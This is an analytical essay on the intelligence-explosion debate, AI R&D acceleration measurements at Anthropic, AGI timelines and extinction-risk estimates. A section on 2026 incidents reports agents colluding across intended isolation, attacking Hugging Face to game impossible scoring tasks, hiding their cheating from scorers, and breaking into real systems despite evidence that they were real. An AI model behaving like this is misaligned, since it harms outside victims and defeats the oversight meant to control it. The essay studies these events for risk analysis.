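Chalmers's premise that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence corresponds roughly to p = 1. In Bostrom's model, p rises towards 2 as the system takes over the work from its human developers. Nobody has measured p for AI research, and it could change as AI improved.

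### Five reasons for doubt

The singularity hypothesis, as Thorstad states it, is that the general intelligence of AI agents will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He disputes only this growth, granting for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level.

Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Most advocates therefore assume faster growth, as in Bostrom's model, where intelligence reaches infinity at 18 months.

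Thorstad replies that rapid growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but growth slowed instead of following von Foerster's curve to infinity. The projection Thorstad cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

The history of population also offers some support to the other side. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites research on the past million years which found that population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. That is growth with p = 2, and it lasted a very long time before it ended.

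One of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt is that the burden of proof falls on those who predict an intelligence explosion. Sustained growth at such rates would be extraordinary, so they need extraordinary evidence, and showing that it is physically possible is not enough.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet the growth of crop yields fell by 15%. The productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same decline, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

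These figures are weaker evidence against an explosion than they look, because the supply of AI systems doing research would grow as AI improved. By 2014, keeping up the pace of chip improvement took 18 times as much research as in 1971. But chip capacity had doubled about every two years, growing roughly 3 million-fold over that period. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, the supply of research could have grown 3 million-fold while the need for it grew 18-fold. This corresponds to a p of about 1.8 in the growth equation.

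Thorstad takes the same figures to show that recalcitrance was rising. The effort needed for each doubling did rise, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Each doubling added far more transistors than the one before, so the effort per added transistor fell steeply.

The figure of 1.8 depends on the assumption that chip research needs only researchers. It also needs factories, machinery and money, so bottlenecks are a stronger objection. If AI can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Chip factories and power stations take time to build, however clever the designer is.

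Physical limits will eventually stop growth too. Circuits overheat if they carry too much power, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. But we cannot tell from these limits how much further present systems can improve, and better algorithms can improve a system without new chips.

Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence grew in proportion to computing power, the computers of 2022 would have been about 33 million times as intelligent as those of 1972, which he finds implausible.

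However, the evidence from chess and Go depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ord points out that the Elo ratings used for chess programs are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points about a hundred to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly while its odds of winning rise exponentially. Ord's point applies less clearly to weather forecasts. It also weakens the case that an explosion has begun, because the exponential curve cited as evidence may be a straight line on another reasonable scale.

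### Is computing power the bottleneck?

Researchers need computer chips to test their ideas about AI, so a million AI systems doing research might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to estimate how serious this problem would be. They imagine an AI that can fully replace a human researcher and ask whether better algorithms could cause an intelligence explosion if the stock of chips stayed the same.

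The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a laboratory can replace one input with another. If the elasticity between computing power and labour is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. An explosion is then possible as long as the supply of labour grows faster than ideas become harder to find.

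If the elasticity of substitution between chips and research labor is below 1, the two are complements, and a shortage of chips limits research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because it would mean human researchers could produce an explosion by themselves.

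They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how the amount of computing power per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages, and fitted two models:

| What research needs besides labour | Estimated elasticity | Implication |
|---|---|---|
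| Computing power | 2.58 | Substitutes, so an explosion is possible |
| Experiments close to the size of the company's largest models | −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero | Complements, so computing power would prevent an explosion |

Both results come from the same companies and years. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, as one would expect if computing power could replace labour. But their largest models also grew so much that an experiment of nearly that size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

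Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used in training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

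Much depends on whether researchers can learn about large models from small ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size gives the same answer, researchers can run a thousand times as many tests on the chips they have. A fixed advantage would not remove the chip bottleneck in the long run, but an AI that kept getting better at learning from small experiments might.

### How long each generation takes

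Time is another possible bottleneck. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if a system became slightly better at research at every instant. In practice, a company trains a model, which then helps to build the next one. Ord calls the length of each such cycle the generation time and argues that it determines what kind of explosion is possible.

If each generation takes exactly one year and adds the square of current ability, an ability of 1 grows to 2 after one year, 6 after two, and 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the next three. The continuous equation with p = 2 reached infinity after one year, but this stepwise version is finite in every year. With a fixed generation time, ability cannot become infinite in any finite period, however large the gains, because only a finite number of generations fit into it.

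Ord proves that ability reaches infinity in finite time exactly when two conditions hold. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to infinity. In symbols, with Tₙ for the length of generation n and ΔIₙ for the gain it brings,

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔIₙ = ∞.

Each condition is necessary, as these examples show:

| Generation times in years | Gain per generation | Infinite in finite time? |
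|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | Any finite amount | No |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Any finite amount | No, because the times add up without limit |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 1 unit every time | Yes, after 2 years |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … units | No, because the total gain never exceeds 2 units |

Shorter generations therefore matter more than larger gains. In the third row, the gains never grow at all, and ability still becomes infinite.

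Generation times are very unlikely to shrink towards zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades to design, and a better way of training models takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but such improvements probably run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Ord therefore thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Growth would speed up while AI shortened the generations, become a very fast exponential once they could get no shorter, and then level off near some ceiling.

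### Fast but finite

This makes a literal infinity improbable, but hardly anyone expected one, and a 3-million-fold increase in five years would still be alarming. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* grants critics that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but defends the possibility that self-improvement could quickly change the abilities of AI models in ways that matter for safety.

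Ord gives an example without an intelligence explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and then never sped it up further, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Safety research, public debate and legislation might not speed up nearly as much. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would also have a much larger lead in ability than it would now.

Some arguments for catastrophe do not rely on the singularity hypothesis, but Thorstad replies that catastrophe is harder to establish without it. If AI improves more slowly, rival systems have time to develop and people have time to react, so it is harder to show that a single system could take over the world. If AI is less powerful, it is harder to show that it could destroy humanity, which even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fail to do. The point about power is good, because a model that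 improves quickly may still lack the means to do such damage. But a steady tenfold speed-up would leave people much less time to react.

### Measurements at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic. It interviewed about 15 people and examined test results for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and surveys of employees. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

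Its main conclusion was that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the organisation as cautioning that it would not be surprising if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the figure was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

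Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He said, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes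 of the speed-up would help others go faster and so increase the risk. That concern is reasonable, but McCandlish acknowledged that the company, which was about to sell shares, also had commercial reasons for secrecy.

These results weaken one earlier argument against self-improvement. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that research was bringing diminishing returns. Yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on research and development had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach full marks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration on several measures of broader ability, apparently beginning with the release of reasoning models in 2024.

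An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up the next one further. AI assistance that makes research twice as fast and stays at that level would not cause one, because it doubles k in the growth equation and leaves p unchanged.

The survey of Anthropic's staff suggests that something is already holding progress back. Users of the best internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet progress only doubled. The staff may have overestimated their productivity, since these were informal polls. But the two figures are compatible if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and did nothing for the other 45%, such as waiting for a model to finish training. Then, even if AI did its share instantly, progress would be only 2.2 times as fast as without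 it.

Code output raises a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa infers in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher achieves, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. A reader objected that easier coding lets people test more ideas but doesn't make good ideas more common.

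METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether the 45% in the example above is a lasting obstacle or one that the next model will remove.

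### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold, and said that Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration.

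On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold for doubling the pace of AI research, though it called this judgement uncertain. A day later it told investors that the company had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true, because the first concerned a single model and the second rested on the company's overall progress and what it expected from future models. Crossing the threshold means that AI is substantially speeding up AI research, but not necessarily that the acceleration will reinforce itself.

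### Open-ended research

These estimates apply best to tasks with clear answers, but AI research also involves deciding what to work on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running well-specified experiments but is still much weaker at choosing research and engineering goals. Citing METR's findings, McCandlish likewise said that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

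This weakness could be the most important bottleneck. Companies have recently improved their models largely by rewarding correct answers, which works well when a computer can check a proof or run a program. Nobody can quickly check whether a research direction will look wise in two years. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it measured may not extend to tasks like this.

AI's weakness in research judgement could also be temporary. Researchers might train judgement by having models predict the results of thousands of past experiments, since those results are known. If each experiment took little enough compute, an AI with mediocre judgement could try a hundred directions and keep the best one, though it would need enough chips to run them.

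### Data that would help

No series of measurements can prove or rule out that AI is heading for infinity. Ord shows that the answer depends on how growth behaves over an unlimited range, and early data cover only a small part of that range. The measurements are also rough. After a year, an error of about a tenth would be enough to confuse p = 0.9 with p = 1.1 in the table above.

Researchers can find out whether each generation of AI speeds up the next, and by how much. Suppose research now runs at twice its old pace, and its speed doubles again with every further year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace. The first year's worth would take six months, the second three months and the third six weeks. In theory, infinitely many of these doublings would fit into a single year, but the minimum time needed to train a model would soon limit the pace. If research instead stayed at twice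 its old pace, ten years' worth of progress would take five years.

Repeating METR's assessment on later models could distinguish between these cases, particularly if the evaluators also recorded changes in staff and computing power. A rise from 2 to 2.5 would fall within the present margin of error, but repeated doublings would not. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, separately for a model's initial training and for the reinforcement learning that follows. If these times stopped falling while models kept improving, that would suggest growth was settling into a steady exponential.

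The choice of measure also matters. One common measure of AI ability is the length of the tasks a model can complete. If a model stopped making mistakes on that kind of task, its score would become infinite, though it might still be poor at creative work or at learning from few examples. A useful set of tests would therefore include research problems without a known answer, and experts would judge the model's answers months later by what came of them.

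The most useful data on computing power would be yearly figures on how each company divides its chips between experiments and training its main models, which would replace the constant one third. Randomised trials, which Whitfill and Wu plan, would be better still. A company could give some research teams ten times as many AI agents but the same number of chips, and other teams ten times as many of both. If the teams with only extra agents made nearly as much progress, chips would be a weak obstacle to an intelligence explosion. If their agents mostly waited for chips, AI research could speed up only about as fast as companies could build data centres.

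## How remote is the risk in 2026?

Critics who call an AI catastrophe remote may mean that it is decades away, that it is improbable, or that nothing like it has ever happened. Events in 2026 changed the evidence about timing and precedent a good deal, but did much less to settle how likely a catastrophe is.

### When very capable AI might arrive

Forecasts made in 2026 for when AI will outperform human professionals range from 2027 to the middle of the century. The latest of these dates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys "superforecasters", who earned the title by predicting geopolitical events accurately, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

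Between 20 April and 11 May the institute asked about AGI, which it defined strictly. A commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such a system before 2100. If it does arrive this century, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

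Those years leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that included, the experts' figures imply a chance of roughly 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Strictly, the panelists were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives. The institute earlier revised its *Introducing LEAP* after critics objected to how it presented another question of this kind.

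AI quickly came close to another of the panel's forecasts. METR measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete with 80% success, based on how long a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the expected rise had happened in under three weeks, with more than seven months of the year left. The panel was probably too cautious about this benchmark, though that does not make the 2050 forecast wrong.

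Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked instead when AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery. In their surveys, run for Anthropic, 91% of the company's staff expected this by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults took part in August, and that the public figure rose to 44% in a September survey.

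Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 or even in 2027. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

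| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
| American adults | A Nobel-level discovery | 39% expect it by 2030 |
| Anthropic staff | The same | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| Patel | At least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
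| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |

### Why the dates differ so much

Some of these forecasts do not conflict. A system could make a great discovery in chemistry and still be a poor accountant, while the institute's definition of AGI requires a system to be good at both. The 91% figure is the share of employees who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, not the probability they give it, and someone who is barely convinced counts as much as someone who is certain. Erdil's 20% chance of an explosion by 2029 is also consistent with his median of 2040 for full automation.

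Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between these forecasts. Patel's milestone demands more skill than the panel's, yet his date is about twenty years earlier. He was writing six months after the panel, when AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and many others, and he gives the speed of this progress as a main reason for changing his mind. Forecasts of AGI often change like this. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* shows that Kokotajlo and a colleague moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

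Erdil and Patel disagree more deeply about whether AI could keep accelerating its own development with a fixed stock of chips. Erdil thinks the evidence for this feedback loop is too weak to make it likely within three years. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already does well. Mathematicians want new theories as well as proofs, but an AI company mostly wants to know which training method works better, which it can learn through persistent trial and error.

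In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) accepts part of this. He expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years, which would make experiments much easier to run. But he thinks this will not make the models "dramatically different in nature", because good ideas will then be scarcer than good execution. Patel's analogy is also weakest here, since testing a training method at full scale takes far more chips than checking a proof by computer.

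The answers also depend on who is asked. Anthropic's employees work with the newest models, but they hardly think more highly of present AI than the public does. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each group believed that a current system could design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten employees expected AI to do this by 2027, against 38% of the public. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how fast AI will progress. People who expect fast progress are more likely to join an AI company, and the company's value depends on that expectation.

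AI could outperform every professional and remain under control, so none of these is a forecast of disaster. But even the panel's median falls within the probable lifetime of most people now alive. Most informed forecasters no longer expect the risk to be remote in the sense of being a problem for later centuries.

### Agents outside their test environments

Until recently, nearly all the evidence that AI agents might escape human control came from theory or staged experiments. In 2026, several agents left test environments and entered the computer systems of organisations not involved in the tests.

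The largest case began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and had looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

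The agents also tried to hide their cheating from the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter account of the investigation, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators describe one agent that declined to take part after concluding that the activity was malicious.

The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days on the premises and had more than a thousand very long records to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove confidential material, but they report that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Their remit did not include the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in.

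In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its own models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration meant that they did. In July the company had considered this closer to an operational failure, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. In the September assessment it withdrew that interpretation and found that the models had discounted good evidence that their targets were real, which it calls "biased reasoning", and had continued when this could do harm, which it calls "recklessness".

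To test this, researchers reran parts of the worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the outside systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, which had stopped during the original incident as soon as it recognised its mistake, continued in most reruns. In a simulation of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

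Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its four cases, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The company was judging its own product, and it has given METR access for an independent inquiry. A misconfiguration cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model also took unauthorised actions.

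AI agents already do harm that nobody intended, and in one case hundreds of them did it together. This gives some support to instrumental convergence. Thorstad objected that an agent will not necessarily seek power just because power would be useful, but many of these agents sought access to other people's computers because it was useful, and few held back.

The agents in these incidents were trying to get a passing score or the answer to an exercise, and the incidents do not show that they aimed to disempower humanity. The incidents also do not show that agents would be able to, since an agent that can break into a company's servers is still very far from being able to overcome governments and armies. All of the agents were doing hacking exercises, and Anthropic's ran without the safeguards in the company's products, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary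 work.

### Estimates of extinction

The best-known figures on probability come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it received answers from 2,778 researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one question was about how likely future progress in AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

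The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers. For example, if five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. Both figures are accurate, so a journalist can quote the mean to alarm readers or the median to reassure them.

The wording of the question also affects the results. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes clear that the lower figure is conditional on people developing AI that outperforms humans at every task. A researcher who sees a 10% risk from such AI if it is built, but only an even chance that anyone will build it, puts the overall risk from it at 5%.

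Who is asked matters even more. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put a very similar question to their audience, the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. People who attend an event about extinction are mostly worried about it already. The survey of researchers could have a milder form of the same bias if worried researchers were more willing to take part.

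Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey and connects it with effective altruism, which critics accuse of distracting society from present harms. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings. Even a perfectly run survey would be limited, because skill at building AI does not make someone an expert on how it could end civilisation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Their estimates could be too low if they have missed good arguments, or more independent if they have missed bad ones that circulate within a small community.

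Well-known individuals' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of nearly 10,000. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20% and Yann LeCun below 0.01%. But such estimates don't all refer to the same event. Dario Amodei's 10% to 25% is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean that everyone dies.

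Adding more opinions does not help if they share a source. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models, when asked the AI Impacts question, gave an average answer of about 10%. Language models learn from what people have written, including these surveys, so 241 models are not comparable to 241 independent experts.

### Why nobody can check the estimates

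Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 10% forecasts by counting how often it rains on those days. If it rains on about 10 of every 100, the forecasts are good. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction can't be checked this way. There are no known planets with advanced AI to compare with ours, and the count of human extinctions on Earth has to be zero while anyone is alive to count.

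Waiting would not settle the matter either, because survival would only weakly favour the lower forecasts and extinction would leave nobody to compare them. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction this century at 5% and another puts it at 20%. Survival is 95% likely if the first is right and 80% likely if the second is. After a century of survival, someone who began with equal trust in both would give the first forecaster only a 54% chance of being right (0.95 ÷ 1.75).

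Superforecasters' good record does not solve this problem, because it comes from questions whose answers became known within a few years. People can check the steps on the way to a catastrophe, such as how fast AI improves and how agents behave when their task conflicts with a rule. The 2026 incidents are evidence about such steps, and they should raise the risk estimate of anyone who doubted that capable agents would break rules in pursuit of a goal. Anyone who already expected this has little reason to change their estimate, and neither person can calculate the probability of extinction from the incidents.

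### A warning shot or a negligent company

People who fear catastrophe see the Hugging Face attack as a prediction coming true. Writers on AI safety had argued for years that a capable system given a narrow goal might take harmful steps to reach it, and that several systems might cooperate in ways their makers had not planned. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack is "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". Her fear is plausible if later systems become much better at avoiding detection, but nothing in the investigation shows that they will.

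California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, drew the opposite lesson when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. He rejected "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a company culture of putting growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

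The suit relies on ordinary law. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public and created a public nuisance, and he wants a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* quotes his summary of the law: "Don’t do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place." A coalition of state attorneys general had already told OpenAI it may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

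Some security specialists agree that the problem is familiar. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar says the OpenAI case is more about containment than about an attacker, and he thinks the security principles of the past thirty years still determine the outcome. He writes for Sophos, which sells security products, but he is largely right about the immediate cause. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated.

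Poor isolation explains how the agents could get out, but not why they did. Negligence in containing them does not excuse their behavior. Bonta makes both charges in his complaint, where he also accuses OpenAI of developing models that disobey instructions, cheat and try to deceive their monitors. His use of the word "foreseeable" helps the other side more than he may have intended, because if the attack was foreseeable, the people who foresaw it deserve some credit for their warnings.

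OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This may be a weak legal defence, because a whole industry can be careless. But it weakens the case for blaming one company's culture, since Anthropic's models also attacked outside systems, and Anthropic has long presented itself as the more cautious of the two.

Ordinary law can probably deal with incidents of this size, because there is a known defendant, the victims can describe the damage, and a court can order better precautions before anything worse happens. It may be too slow to deal with a catastrophe. California sued four months after the attack, which is quick for a lawsuit, but an AI system can do serious damage in a weekend.

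### Observations that would favour each reading

If negligence is the main problem, better precautions should largely solve it. Companies have now promised stronger isolation and monitoring, so serious incidents should become rare even as agents become more capable and more common. Investigators should also be able to trace the behaviour to particular faults in training and remove it. The fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulated test is weak early evidence for this, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the situation was simulated, and they might behave differently when they believe it is real. The suit offers a further check on Bonta's explanation, which will be much more plausible than it is now if companies with strict procedures have far fewer incidents than careless ones.

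The case for fearing catastrophe would be stronger if agents kept breaking out of well-secured environments, or did similar things in everyday work where nobody had asked them to hack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to establish, after each case, whether an agent deceived people, whether agents colluded, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned remedy addresses the cause. Regular evidence that agents deceive people, and not just automated scorers, would be much more worrying than another break-in. The most serious sign would be an agent that kept its access or resisted being switched off after its task was over, because the pursuit of a good score could no longer explain its actions.

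The forecasts of timing can be tested sooner. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and expects people to lose control soon afterwards unless the companies slow down substantially. Erdil predicts that by the end of that year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed. If Erdil is right about 2027, people will have more time to find out why the agents of 2026 behaved as they did.

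## Does concern about AI catastrophe depend on longtermism?

An AI catastrophe would kill people who are alive now, so someone can reject longtermism and still worry about it. Critics often argue against the worry by arguing against longtermism, but this works only if extinction is so terrible solely because it would prevent trillions of future lives. Whether present lives alone justify spending on prevention depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the spending would reduce the risk.

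### Objections to longtermism

One objection to longtermism is that nobody can foresee the effects of an action over thousands of years. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. A driver who stops for a pedestrian slightly changes when several people get home. That may affect which children they conceive, and those children will have descendants. Longtermists reply that the unknown effects of everyday acts are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. They say preventing extinction is different because extinction is permanent.

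This reply is weaker for AI than it sounds, because there are specific reasons to expect the same policy to have both good and bad effects. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists more than a dozen ways a campaign to pause AI could backfire. For instance, a pause might push development into the military, or allow hardware to improve so much that AI advances more abruptly afterwards. If we can't tell whether a pause makes extinction more or less likely, knowing how many future lives are at stake does not help us decide whether to pause. But this uncertainty is about the next few decades, so it is just as much of a problem for people who care only about the living.

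Fanaticism is the charge that longtermists let tiny probabilities of vast benefits determine their choices. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a trillion trillion lives is worth a trillion lives in expectation, so someone who only maximised expected value would let a billion people die to take that chance. Longtermists answer that this conclusion is surprisingly hard to avoid. Suppose we would always give up a hundredth of our chance of success if success would then save ten times as many lives. Each trade looks sensible, but after about 2,300 of them the chance of saving anyone has fallen from certainty to roughly one in 10 billion. To avoid this result, we would have to refuse one of the trades, and it is difficult to say which.

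The charge also fits some arguments about AI better than others. The median estimate of 5% in the survey of AI researchers is not tiny. The chance that one donor's money makes the difference may well be tiny, but so is the chance that one person's vote decides a national election.

According to person-affecting views, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Failing to create a happy person wrongs no one, so on these views the generations that extinction would prevent do not make extinction worse. Thorstad mentions this as one reason to deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. The usual reply is an example from Derek Parfit. If a government uses up a country's resources, its policy also affects who meets whom and therefore who is born, and after two centuries everyone alive may owe their existence to it. As long as their lives are worth living, the policy has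 not made any of them worse off, yet most people still think it was wrong.

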